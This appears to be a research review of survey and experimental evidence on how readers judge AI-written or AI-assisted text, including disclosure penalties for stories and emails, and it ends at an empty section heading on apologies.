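# Public Dislike of AI-Written Text, and Whether It Makes AI Writing Help Backfire on Its Users

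## AI writing help and how its reception is measured

AI writing assistance is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help produce a text that a person sends or signs. It ranges from correcting commas to composing a whole letter. Many people now write this way, and many also say they dislike reading the result. In experiments, readers often think less of a text or its author once they learn that AI was involved, but the same help can make the writer seem clearer or more competent to readers who don't know about it. Whether the help backfires on its user depends on how these two effects compare, which may differ between a condolence note and a cover letter.

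### One email, four amounts of help

For example, a consultant named Maya might need to tell her client Dana that a report will be late. Her own draft reads: "Hi Dana, the report wont be ready friday, the survey data came in late. I can get it to you by the 14th. Sorry about this."

Maya could ask a model to proofread it. The model adds an apostrophe to "wont", capitalizes "friday", and changes nothing else. If she asks for a rewording instead, she could get, "I'm sorry, but the report won't be ready on Friday because the survey data reached us late. You will have it by the 14th." This keeps her facts and apology but changes most of her phrasing. She may not notice that it also makes her promise firmer, by changing "I can get it to you" to "you will have it".

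Or she could skip the draft and type notes such as "late, data delay, new date 14th, apologise". The model then determines the wording, the tone and how much regret the email expresses. She could also type only "write to Dana that the report is late". That request gives no reason or new date, so the model has to leave gaps, stay vague or make something up. The email will include an apology mainly because such emails usually do.

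All four emails are AI-assisted text. Unless Maya rewrites them before sending, the emails from the notes and from the one-line request are also AI-generated text, meaning that almost all of the wording comes from a model. Maya could truthfully say "I used AI for this email" about any of the four. This is a problem for researchers, because Dana may picture the one-line request when Maya only used AI to fix an apostrophe.

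### How many people write with AI

The newest figures on writing come from the polling firm YouGov, whose *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025, and 17% use it at least weekly, up from 12%. In the August 2025 poll, 76% of people aged 65 and over never wrote with AI, compared with 43% of adults under 30. How well people thought they wrote made little difference to their use of AI.

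Questions about specific tasks give lower numbers. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, 28% had used AI for "writing something for them". Many people who only proofread with AI would probably not count that. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll from the same month with the research group Epoch AI, found that 59% of AI users write or edit text with it. About half of adults counted as users, so this is roughly 30% of all adults.

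Poll results differ on how many people use AI for emails. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reported that 34% of US adults had used AI for writing emails. Nine months later, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reported that only 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, and that 52% had not and would not consider it. Use is unlikely to have fallen by two-fifths while every other indicator rose, so the gap more likely comes from the questions' wording and the different panels of respondents. Together, these polls suggest that roughly 30% to 50% of US adults have written with AI at least once, and that about one in six do so every week.

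Most people who write with AI don't have it write the whole text. In an April 2026 YouGov survey that allowed several answers, 45% of those who use AI to write had it reword particular sentences, 38% had it write parts of a text and 32% had it revise whole texts. Another 22% had it write entire documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% sent such texts without editing. Because only 41% of the sample wrote with AI, that last group is about 6% of adults. These figures are self-reported, and some people might not want to admit sending an unedited AI-written message.

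Workers commonly seem to edit AI output lightly, if at all. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or redid 5%. The survey covered ten tasks, including data analysis and software design, so the figures describe office work in general more than writing.

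Nearly all of these numbers are American, but general use of AI looks similar elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 51% of respondents across six countries use tools such as ChatGPT weekly, compared with 49% in the United States. Readers now encounter a fair amount of AI-written text whether or not they use the tools. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on one in ten sampled web pages.

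### Disliking AI, the text or the writer

People who say they hate AI writing may mean the technology, the text or the person who sent it. News stories about polls often don't distinguish between the three.

Many people are wary of AI. In the March poll by Quinnipiac University, 80% of adults were somewhat or very concerned about it, and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that four in ten expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Much of this worry concerns jobs, privacy and data centers, which have little to do with a late report. The worry also doesn't stop people from using AI. The Pew survey found that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also more likely to expect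 harm from it. So Dana's opinion of AI companies is weak evidence of how she will take Maya's email.

Dana may also dislike the text itself because she finds the email padded, bland or oddly formal, even if she has no idea that a model wrote it. Better models or better editing could fix those problems.

They would help less if the complaint were about Maya herself. Dana could think the email was good and still conclude that Maya could not be bothered to write three sentences to a paying client, or that the apology was not really hers. This reaction is the most likely to make the help backfire, because it is about a person Dana will deal with again. Researchers usually measure it by asking readers to rate the author's competence, warmth, sincerity or trustworthiness.

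Fear of such judgments does not seem to keep most non-users away from chatbots. In the Pew survey, six in ten people who do not use chatbots named lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than one in five cited fear of judgment. But Pew asked about using chatbots at all, which is mostly private, and a person who happily looks up recipes with one may still worry about what a client will think of AI-written text.

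### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest way to find out how people react to AI-written text is to ask them. Surveys can reach a representative sample of a whole country, and they are good at showing which uses people consider acceptable. But respondents don't have to read any AI-written text. Each one imagines a different "AI-written email" and predicts how they would react to it, and people are not especially reliable at predicting their reactions.

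In a label experiment, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author or method differs. Researchers might show Maya's reworded email to several hundred people, telling a random half that she wrote it alone and the other half that AI helped her. Because the split is random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the statement. If the group told about AI rates Maya lower, the gap is the disclosure penalty. The design also separates dislike of the text from the effect of being told that AI helped. If the group told about AI finds the email duller, the wording can't explain the difference, because both groups read the same words.

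A label experiment cannot show whether the rewording improved the email, because everyone reads the reworded version. To measure that, researchers use a blind comparison, in which readers judge AI-assisted and unassisted texts without being told which is which. If the assisted emails score higher, the difference is the gain from AI help when readers are not told about it. The better studies randomly assign which writers get a model, because people who choose to use AI may be better or worse writers than people who do not. Readers may still suspect AI use, so it is safer to describe them as "not told" than as "unaware".

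Field data cover outcomes outside the laboratory, such as whether a client renewed a contract, an applicant got a job, or anyone answered a message. Writers care about these outcomes, and the readers have real stakes. But researchers have less control than in a laboratory. People who use AI may differ from those who do not in skill, age or hurry, and researchers can rarely tell which readers noticed the AI. A field experiment can address the differences between users and non-users by giving the tool to some people at random, but this does not show which readers noticed the AI.

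Some invented numbers show why neither a label experiment nor a blind comparison can settle whether the help pays. Say that readers rate Maya's competence from 1 to 7:

| What readers see | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Maya's own email | 5.0 |
| The reworded email, with no mention of AI | 5.5 |
| The reworded email, with a note that AI helped | 4.8 |

A label experiment compares the reworded email with and without the note and finds a penalty of 0.7 points. That overstates how much Maya loses by using AI, because the help had already raised her score. She would have scored 5.0 writing the email alone, so with the note she ends up 0.2 worse off. A blind comparison of her own email with the reworded one, without the note, finds a gain of 0.5, which holds only as long as Dana does not find out about the help. Maya needs both numbers, ideally for the same sort of email and reader, and some idea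 of how often readers learn about the help. An experiment with all three versions is therefore more useful to her than two separate studies whose texts and readers differ.

### Sizes, null results and old models

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing a plan, before they collect the data, that states what they expect, whom they will recruit, what they will measure and how they will analyse the results. Preregistration matters in label experiments because readers often answer a dozen questions about the author, and with so many, one may show a difference by chance. A team without a prior plan can then build its paper around that result, perhaps without meaning to.

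An effect size states how large a difference is, which is separate from how confident anyone can be that it exists. Studies use different rating scales, so to compare them researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If ratings of Maya have a standard deviation of 1.4, her 0.7-point penalty is half a standard deviation, or a d of 0.5. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about 69% of readers who did not see the note would rate her above the average rating from readers who did. That share would be 58% at a d of 0.2 and 50% if the note made no difference. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

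Small effects are easy to miss. Suppose the true penalty is a d of 0.2 and a team shows each version of the email to 100 readers. With the usual statistical test, the team would detect the penalty only about three times in ten. Otherwise it would report "no significant difference", which a hurried reader would take to mean that nobody minds. The team would need about 400 readers per version to detect an effect that small four times out of five. A null result from 100 readers per version is decent evidence against a large penalty but poor evidence against a small one. The same caution applies to polls. In April 2026, YouGov found that 54% of Americans never wrote with AI, with a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the later figure of 51% could be noise. The fall from 60% over a full year is harder to attribute to noise.

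Studies commonly take a year or more to design, run and get through peer review, so new papers often test models that most people have already stopped using. This affects blind comparisons most directly, because their results depend on how well the model wrote. A gain in clarity from an old model probably understates what a current one can do. Label experiments depend more on what readers think of AI use, which is also changing. More Americans expect harm from AI than a year earlier, and more use it to write, so a penalty measured in 2023 could be larger or smaller by now.

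## What people say about AI-written text in surveys

Surveys about AI-written text mostly find dislike, but the amount varies a lot with the kind of text and how much of the work the AI did. The broadest comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025). In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 US adults, recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, to imagine seven situations in which they learn afterward that AI was involved. In one, they see a painting they really like and later learn that AI made it. Pew asked whether this would make them "like the painting more, like the painting less or not change your views".

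| What respondents learn about AI's role | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| Decides whether they get a loan | 57% | 35% |
| Wrote a news article they felt informed by | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a promising medical treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Answered them in a customer service chat | 41% | 53% |
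| Created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Respondents reacted more negatively to the candidate's speech than to the loan decision, even though AI only "helped" with the speech and a loan can determine whether someone gets a house. Only 3% said they would like the candidate more.

Part of the difference may arise because Pew asked people to judge the candidate in the question about the speech, but the work itself in the questions about the article, painting and song. People can enjoy a song no matter who made it, but voters listen to a speech partly to learn what the candidate believes, and if a model helped write it, they may wonder which beliefs are the candidate's own. Pew also notes that Americans generally view AI in politics negatively, so some of the 71% may have been thinking more of fake videos than of speechwriting.

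Pew did not ask how people would feel about a hired speechwriter, so it is unclear how much of the 71% is an objection to AI rather than to politicians reading out words they did not write. AI probably accounts for a good deal of it, since it is widely known that politicians use speechwriters.

The scenarios are also closer to exposure, where readers learn of undisclosed AI use from someone other than the writer, than to disclosure, where the writer or publisher tells them. Some respondents may have been reacting to the thought of being fooled. A candidate who mentioned the AI help at the start might get a milder reaction, but Pew's questions don't test this.

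Young adults were much harsher about AI art than older adults, even though they are far more likely to write with AI. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% would like the song less, compared with 36% and 26% of people aged 65 and over. Reactions to the news article differed by race, with 62% of White adults saying they would like it less, compared with 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults.

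### Whether people would rather read a human

The polling firm Ipsos gives Americans a more direct choice. It reminds them that AI tools already create text, images and films, then asks "how much you would prefer human-driven content or AI-driven content", according to EMARKETER's *Preference for Human-Created Content Among US Adults, 2023-2025* (2025). About three in four want humans to create news and entertainment, according to Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, and the figures have changed little over time. But "AI-driven" suggests that the model controls the content, so these answers are weak evidence of how people feel about an email that a model only reworded.

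In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,014 British adults about news articles written partly by a language model. 72% said this would make them less likely to read the article, and 3% said more likely. People who had already read AI-generated content gave similar answers, with 73% saying less likely and 9% more likely.

Many people also object to AI-written books. *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises*, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes a poll YouGov ran with a marketing firm. Respondents were asked to imagine finding out that AI had written a book they had read. Finding out would leave 44% feeling "much less fulfilled" and 17% somewhat less, while 20% would feel no different. Few accepted AI even in the background, with 24% saying it was fine for outlining and 11% for coming up with ideas. The word "fulfilled" suits novels better than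 informational books, so people who read mostly for information might have answered a plainer question more mildly.

People may dislike AI-written text simply because they think AI writes badly, and many do think so for some kinds of writing. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 46% of respondents said AI is worse than people at writing news articles, and 17% said it is better. For TV scripts, 48% said worse and 14% said better. But for translation, 42% said AI is better and 22% said it is worse. A machine translation is also AI-written text, in the sense that the model picks every word, but a person has already decided what the text says. People may mind machine-made wording less when the content came from a human, which would help writers who bring their own draft.

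In July 2026, YouGov found Americans about evenly divided on whether AI thinks better (33%) or worse (29%) than the average person. They rated its creativity lower, with 25% placing it above a person's and 37% below. Heavy users were more likely than non-users to rate AI above humans. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people with a high opinion of it may use it more, and a single poll can't show which.

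Many people who write with AI also read books. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) surveyed 1,147 US adult citizens in late August 2025 and found that 73% of those who write with AI had read or listened to a book in the past year, compared with 62% of those who don't. Age and education might explain the difference.

### The comfort gap in news

Surveys distinguish most clearly between different amounts of AI help when they ask about news. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. On average, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some AI help, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12% with news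 made entirely by AI. The institute calls this difference the "comfort gap".

Only 62% of people said they were comfortable with news made entirely by humans. That share falls to 43% when AI gives some help, 21% when AI takes the lead with human oversight, and 12% when no human oversees it. People evidently care more about who does the main work than about whether a human checks it afterwards. They may doubt that the checking happens, since only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. That figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it.

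The institute also asked about particular tasks. Using AI to fix an article's spelling and grammar was acceptable to 55%, and using it for translation to 53%, not far below the 62% for all-human news. Fewer people accepted AI headlines (41%), AI rewrites of an article for different audiences (30%), or an artificial presenter or author (19%). The gap appeared in all six countries, but it was smaller in Japan and Argentina than in Denmark and the UK.

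Respondents expected news made mostly by AI to benefit publishers more than readers. The share who thought it would be cheaper to make than news by a human journalist was 39 points higher than the share who thought it would cost more. Those who expected it to be less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to be more trustworthy by 19 points. If people are similarly suspicious of a colleague's AI-written email, they may assume that the AI saved the sender time without benefiting the reader.

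British answers about disclosure follow a similar order. In the February 2026 poll, 91% told YouGov that journalists should disclose an AI-written article that no human had edited, and 80% still wanted disclosure if a human had. The share fell to 71% for article summaries, 60% for ideas and 49% for proofreading. The last figure is surprisingly high, since AI proofreading is close to what an ordinary spellchecker does. But saying yes in a poll takes little effort, and respondents might not want to read a notice on every article that AI had proofread.

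A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway, for a total of nine countries. The share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI was still 12%, although the share who had used AI to get information in the past week had risen from 24% to 38% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The change of countries makes the comparison rough, but a large rise in comfort should still have been visible.

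The institute's larger annual survey, the Digital News Report, asked about trust in chatbots' answers to news questions. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition, which surveyed 97,520 people in 48 markets in January and February. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. Chatbots' answers were trusted by 20% of people, compared with 37% for news overall and 22% for news on social media. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbot answers. Respondents were judging answers that come straight from a machine, so these figures are more comparable to the 12% for all-AI news than to any figure for journalists who draft with AI.

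### Polls about AI in general

Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast. General worries about AI like this one are weak evidence of how people would react to an email reworded by AI.

Some of the unease is about being judged by AI, and many people who feel it presumably don't mind reading AI-written text. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 27% of US adults said they use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on things like hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

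The Reuters Institute's 2025 news survey shows how misleading a general average can be. Averaged across all the sectors in the survey, 29% of people expected AI to make their dealings with organisations better and 22% expected it to make them worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists for healthcare, science and search engines. Pessimists were ahead only for news media, government and politicians. Someone relying on the average would have expected people to mildly welcome AI-written news and speeches, but these got some of the worst reactions from Pew's respondents.

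### From stated dislike to actual reactions

The people who gave all of these answers knew that AI was involved. In ordinary life readers often don't know this, because they usually have to be told or work it out. Simon reports that 24% of people across the nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying content was made with AI. In the six-country survey a year earlier, only about 15% said they always or often suspected AI behind an unlabelled news story.

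Few people are sure they could tell AI-written text from human text. When YouGov asked in August 2025 how well people could detect AI-written text, 8% said very well and 32% somewhat well. In April 2026 YouGov asked how often people could tell it from human text, and 7% said always and 18% usually. The drop from 40% to 25% probably comes from the wording, since a person can be somewhat good at detecting AI text and still fail half the time. Both polls recorded opinions about this skill, and measuring the skill itself requires tests with real texts.

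Readers who take a dash as proof of AI would also wrongly suspect many people who write without it. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 41% of Americans said they use dashes very or somewhat often when they write without any help. Among those who called themselves very good writers, the figure was 54%.

Surveys like Pew's also count how many people would react badly without measuring how badly. Suppose that listeners rate a candidate from 1 to 7, that 71% take off one point on learning of the AI help, and that 3% add one. The average falls by 0.68 points, which is a serious loss. If each of them moves only a quarter of a point, it falls by 0.17, which few campaigns would notice. Pew would report 71% both times. The chance of finding out then reduces the loss further:

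expected loss = chance that a reader learns of the AI use × average fall in rating among readers who learn of it

If the chance of being found out is one in ten, the 0.68 becomes about 0.07. For a politician, that chance isn't really fixed, because one journalist who finds out can tell everybody. An email to one client carries less of that risk, but the client may matter far more to the sender than any one voter does to a candidate.

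The 72% of Britons who said they would be less likely to read a partly AI-written article may have overstated their reaction, since they were picturing the label without the headline that might have made them click. Other respondents may have understated theirs, since some people who told Pew that their view would not change might feel differently about a message from a friend. Reports of past behaviour, such as those of software developers who say they stop reading when a text seems AI-written, are somewhat better evidence. Experiments with labelled political messages can test reactions directly.

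Despite worry about AI, the share of US adults who had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University. Some people must even object to AI help in a speech while using AI for their own writing. Pew found that 71% object to such help, and in the August 2025 YouGov survey, 37% of respondents wrote with AI at least rarely. These figures add up to 108%, so if both samples represent the country, at least 8% of adults belong to both groups. If objecting to AI help in a speech and writing with AI were unrelated, the overlap would be about 26%. The overlap has probably grown as more people write with AI, unless the objections have faded.

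Some people admit to a double standard. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, a trade-press article, reports that half of adults would publish work created mainly by AI without disclosing it, although they think other people should disclose it. This is a single figure about hypothetical conduct and deserves less weight than Pew's. The result is still plausible, because people know how much thought they put into their own AI-assisted text and have to guess at everyone else's. Using AI to write while objecting to some of its uses by others is also not always hypocritical. A voter can reasonably have a model fix the grammar in an email to the landlord and still want a candidate's promises to be the candidate's own.

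## Stories labelled as written by AI

In the YouGov poll about books, 61% of respondents expected to feel less fulfilled if they learned that AI had written a book they had read. When researchers give people a story and tell some of them that AI wrote it, those readers usually rate it lower, but only by a few percent.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by the business school researchers Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of label experiments on creative writing. They ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants from March 2023 to June 2024. In a typical one, Americans on the paid survey platform Prolific read a short poem or story by ChatGPT. A random half saw a truthful note that AI had written it, and the rest saw a note crediting "a participant in a prior study". Everyone then rated the text, in the early experiments for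 creativity, quality and enjoyment on scales from 1 to 7, and in most of the later ones for overall appeal.

The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across all 16 experiments, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

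The team's *Online Appendix* reports each experiment's results, and some experiments found no clear penalty on some measures. In an experiment with 2,755 readers, the preregistered analysis found a clear baseline penalty for enjoyment but none for creativity or quality. In another, with 864 readers, a plain AI label had no clear effect on appeal. Experiments should sometimes miss a penalty this small, so these results are weak evidence against the average penalty.

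ChatGPT wrote nearly all the texts in the study, so the label might hurt only mediocre writing. To test this, the team took five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022 and told some of 1,572 readers that AI had written them. The false label lowered appeal by 0.39 points. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) reports that researchers there had already found the same pattern. Readers gave lower ratings to stories they thought AI had written, whoever the real author was. Being falsely suspected of using AI can therefore hurt a writer about as much as being correctly labelled as having used it.

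### Attempts to remove the penalty

The researchers spent much of the project trying to remove the penalty by varying the text, the instructions to readers and the description of the AI.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person | Differed for enjoyment of poems, but not clearly for prose |
| Poem or prose, happy or sad | Weak and inconsistent differences |
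| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Judging the text as art or for its quality and coherence | No clear difference |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No clear difference |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, but not in later ones |

In the first experiment on characters, with 2,739 readers, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens. When the team rewrote the stories and repeated the experiment with 3,510 readers, this difference disappeared. Animal characters now made the penalty larger for creativity and quality, which they had not done before. Without the repeat, the team could have published a finding about aliens that was probably chance, even though it is easy to think of a reason for it, such as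 readers not expecting a writer to know how aliens feel.

Humanising the AI with a name, a picture and friendlier language increased the AI label's penalty on a story's appeal in one experiment, but two close repeats with about 900 readers each found no such effect.

### Telling readers that AI only helped

Several of the experiments also tested a label saying that a person wrote the text using AI. This is closer to how most people write with AI, and one might expect readers to mind it less.

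Readers minded stories labelled as joint work with AI about as much as stories labelled as written by AI alone. In an experiment with 665 readers, Raj, Berg and Seamans labelled stories as written by a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. Both AI labels lowered the stories' appeal. The label for joint work lowered it slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance. With the prize-winning stories, the penalties were nearly the same, at 0.390 points for joint work and 0.393 for AI alone.

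This is bad news for writers who hope that saying "I only used it a little" will protect them. However, readers were told only that the author had used an AI model, and they had to guess how much, as Maya's client would with her email. No label described a specific use, such as suggesting a plot twist or correcting the commas, so a narrower statement might put readers off less.

The human author in these comparisons was also an unnamed stranger. A novelist's regular readers might be more forgiving of AI use because they already like her books, or less forgiving because they feel misled.

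### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj, Berg and Seamans think the penalty arises mainly because readers find AI writing less authentic. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking whether one thing affects another by way of a third. It splits the effect of the label in two:

total effect of the label = direct effect + (effect of the label on authenticity × effect of authenticity on the rating)

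Suppose the AI label lowers a story's appeal by 0.35 points and its perceived authenticity by 1 point. Suppose also that among readers shown the same label, each extra point of perceived authenticity goes with 0.3 extra points of appeal. Authenticity would then account for 0.3 of the 0.35-point drop in appeal, leaving a direct effect of 0.05 points.

In almost every experiment that measured authenticity, the penalty for stories labelled as written by AI was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for authenticity. In the one exception, the adjustment reduced the penalty on creativity but did not remove it. In two experiments, the researchers also asked readers whether they felt that AI threatened their identity, but this feeling did not explain the penalty.

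Readers got their labels at random, so the AI label does make a text seem less authentic. The link from authenticity to appeal is only a correlation, because the perception of authenticity was not randomised. A reader may call a story inauthentic because it was boring. A general distaste for AI could also make readers rate a story as both less authentic and less appealing.

The team's results strengthen this worry, because many other measures explained the penalty about as well. Depending on the experiment, these included how much effort readers saw in the text, how meaningful they found it, how much they liked the author, and how well they thought the author understood human feelings. With the prize-winning stories, adjusting for the author's perceived cognitive abilities alone removed the penalty. Since so many measures can each account for the whole effect, they probably overlap a great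 deal, and some may just reflect readers' overall impression.

The researchers favour authenticity as the explanation because it worked most consistently and was still linked to the ratings after they adjusted for the other measures. They also call it "the most elegant explanation", but elegance is a matter of taste. A better test would change authenticity directly, for example by telling some readers that the AI-assisted story retells something that happened to the author.

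There is some evidence that a label changes how people read a text, as well as how they score it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University, describes earlier experiments with identical metaphors.

 

Haverals and Martin describe experiments in which readers found metaphors more meaningful, and processed them faster, when they believed the author was a famous poet rather than a computer program. For their own experiment, they asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a particular literary style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that the same text got significantly different ratings depending on its label, even though whether a text matches a style is a fairly technical question.

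### A smaller experiment with no clear penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or with no author named. The analysis covered 254 people.

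On an index that averaged creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. That drop of about 4% is close to the 6.2% in the larger project. The main difference is that this experiment was less precise. With roughly 80 readers per label, its data are consistent with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. If the true penalty were 6.2%, an experiment this size would detect it only about one time in four. The two results therefore don't conflict, and the smaller experiment is decent evidence against a large penalty for short, light fiction.

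The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37. If readers simply marked down stories labelled as AI-written, one would expect these to score between the other two groups. This result could also be due to chance, or readers may just prefer a story that has an author.

About one in seven of the 300 people recruited could not correctly recall who the label said had written the story, even though the story was very short and they had seen the label right before it. Todasco and Cesare excluded them, as planned. Outside an experiment, such readers would presumably not judge a story more harshly for being labelled as AI-written, and a line on a novel's copyright page is even easier to miss.

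The label's effect also varied with readers' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such difference. This was not one of the three listed hypotheses, and 254 people is a small sample for comparing subgroups. Raj, Berg and Seamans found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools, but familiarity differs from approval, since someone can use ChatGPT every day and still not want it in novels.

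### Guesses about effort

Todasco and Cesare also asked how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 with no label and 6 with the AI label. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses.)

The guesses matter because people tend to judge quality by apparent effort, a habit called the effort heuristic, which Kruger and colleagues described in 2004. This is often sensible. A poem's quality, for example, is hard to judge, and a poet who spent a week on it has had time to fix the bad lines. The habit works less well for AI, which can produce a polished page in seconds.

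Readers who guessed longer writing times did enjoy the stories more, including those who knew that their story was labelled as AI-written. But this may be partly because people who liked a story assumed that it took longer to write. Given how much enjoyment rose with guessed time, the AI label should have lowered enjoyment of *The Endless Summer* by about 1 point, but readers enjoyed it slightly more with the AI label (4.88) than with the human one (4.79). For *Firefly Summer*, the expected drop was about 0.6 points and the actual drop was 0.56.

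Effort therefore has the same weakness as authenticity as an explanation. The label clearly changes how much effort readers think went into a story, but nobody has shown in these experiments that perceived effort changes the ratings. Researchers could test this fairly directly by telling some readers, chosen at random, that an AI-assisted story took ten minutes and telling the rest that it took ten weeks.

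### Whether readers like the AI stories themselves

Raj says in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) that his team's experiments do not establish whether AI writes good fiction.

For *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The stories were labelled, truthfully or falsely, as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement (Il Foglio, *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’*, 2026). They also rated stories higher when the label named a human author. ChatGPT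 stories falsely labelled as human-written scored highest (The Star, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, 2026).

Every reader in this experiment saw a label, so the results don't show readers changing their minds about a story after learning who wrote it. The text and the label had separate effects, and readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written. Another 905 people tried to pick out the human story from a pair, and did no better than guessing. The experiment used only three stories of each kind, which is a small sample however many people read them, and three better human stories might have reversed the result.

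The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a blind test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by ChatGPT and some by established authors including himself. Lawrence (2025) found that the AI stories scored higher on average and that one of them came first. He warns that the test was not rigorous, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* quotes him saying that he hates that AI can do this.

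If AI stories score about 6% higher and an AI label lowers scores by about 6%, an honest label would roughly cancel the gain. Those figures come from different experiments, but *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, from 2024, found something similar within one project. Participants shared a personal story and then read others. Without author labels, they felt more empathy for stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to their own (4.30) than for stories by other people (3.96). With labels, the difference was no longer significant (4.02 and 3.93). ChatGPT had an advantage because it could tailor its stories to the reader. When the researchers used ready-made ChatGPT stories, readers felt less empathy for them than for the human ones, even without labels.

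### A novelist who uses AI for part of a book

A novelist might ask a model for plot ideas, write most chapters herself and let the model draft a few scenes. The ideas could well improve the book. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), readers found stories more enjoyable and better written when the writers had access to up to five AI ideas.

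She should probably take part in the planning, though. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) compared several ways of dividing the work. When people mainly approved what the AI produced, their stories were less interesting than those they had written without AI, scoring 4.72 compared with 4.96. There was no such decline when people took an active part in the ideas and outline.

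If she then tells readers only that she "used AI", the best guess is that they will rate the book as if AI had written all of it, a few percent lower than they otherwise would. This is an extrapolation from texts that take minutes to read, and the data ended in mid-2024, so the penalty may have changed since.

Lower ratings might not mean fewer readers. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College ran an experiment in which 654 people started a short story and could pay or work to finish it. Those who saw an AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much for the rest. This held even for the 36% who said they value human writing more. Raj, Berg and Seamans got a similar result when they asked 864 readers to give up a 10-cent bonus for another text. The stakes in both experiments were small compared with the money and time it takes to buy and read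 a novel.

Sales data look worse for a novelist who uses AI. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions Tuhin Chakrabarty's analysis of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. But people who generate whole books may also spend less on editing, covers and marketing, so the analysis is weak evidence about sales for a careful novelist who had help with a few scenes.

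Her bigger risk is probably the minority of readers who strongly dislike AI, because they are the most likely not to recommend her book, and new novels depend heavily on recommendations. If she mentions the AI, she would do better to say which parts she used it for, because a vague note lets those readers assume it wrote the whole book.

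## Apologies and other personal messages

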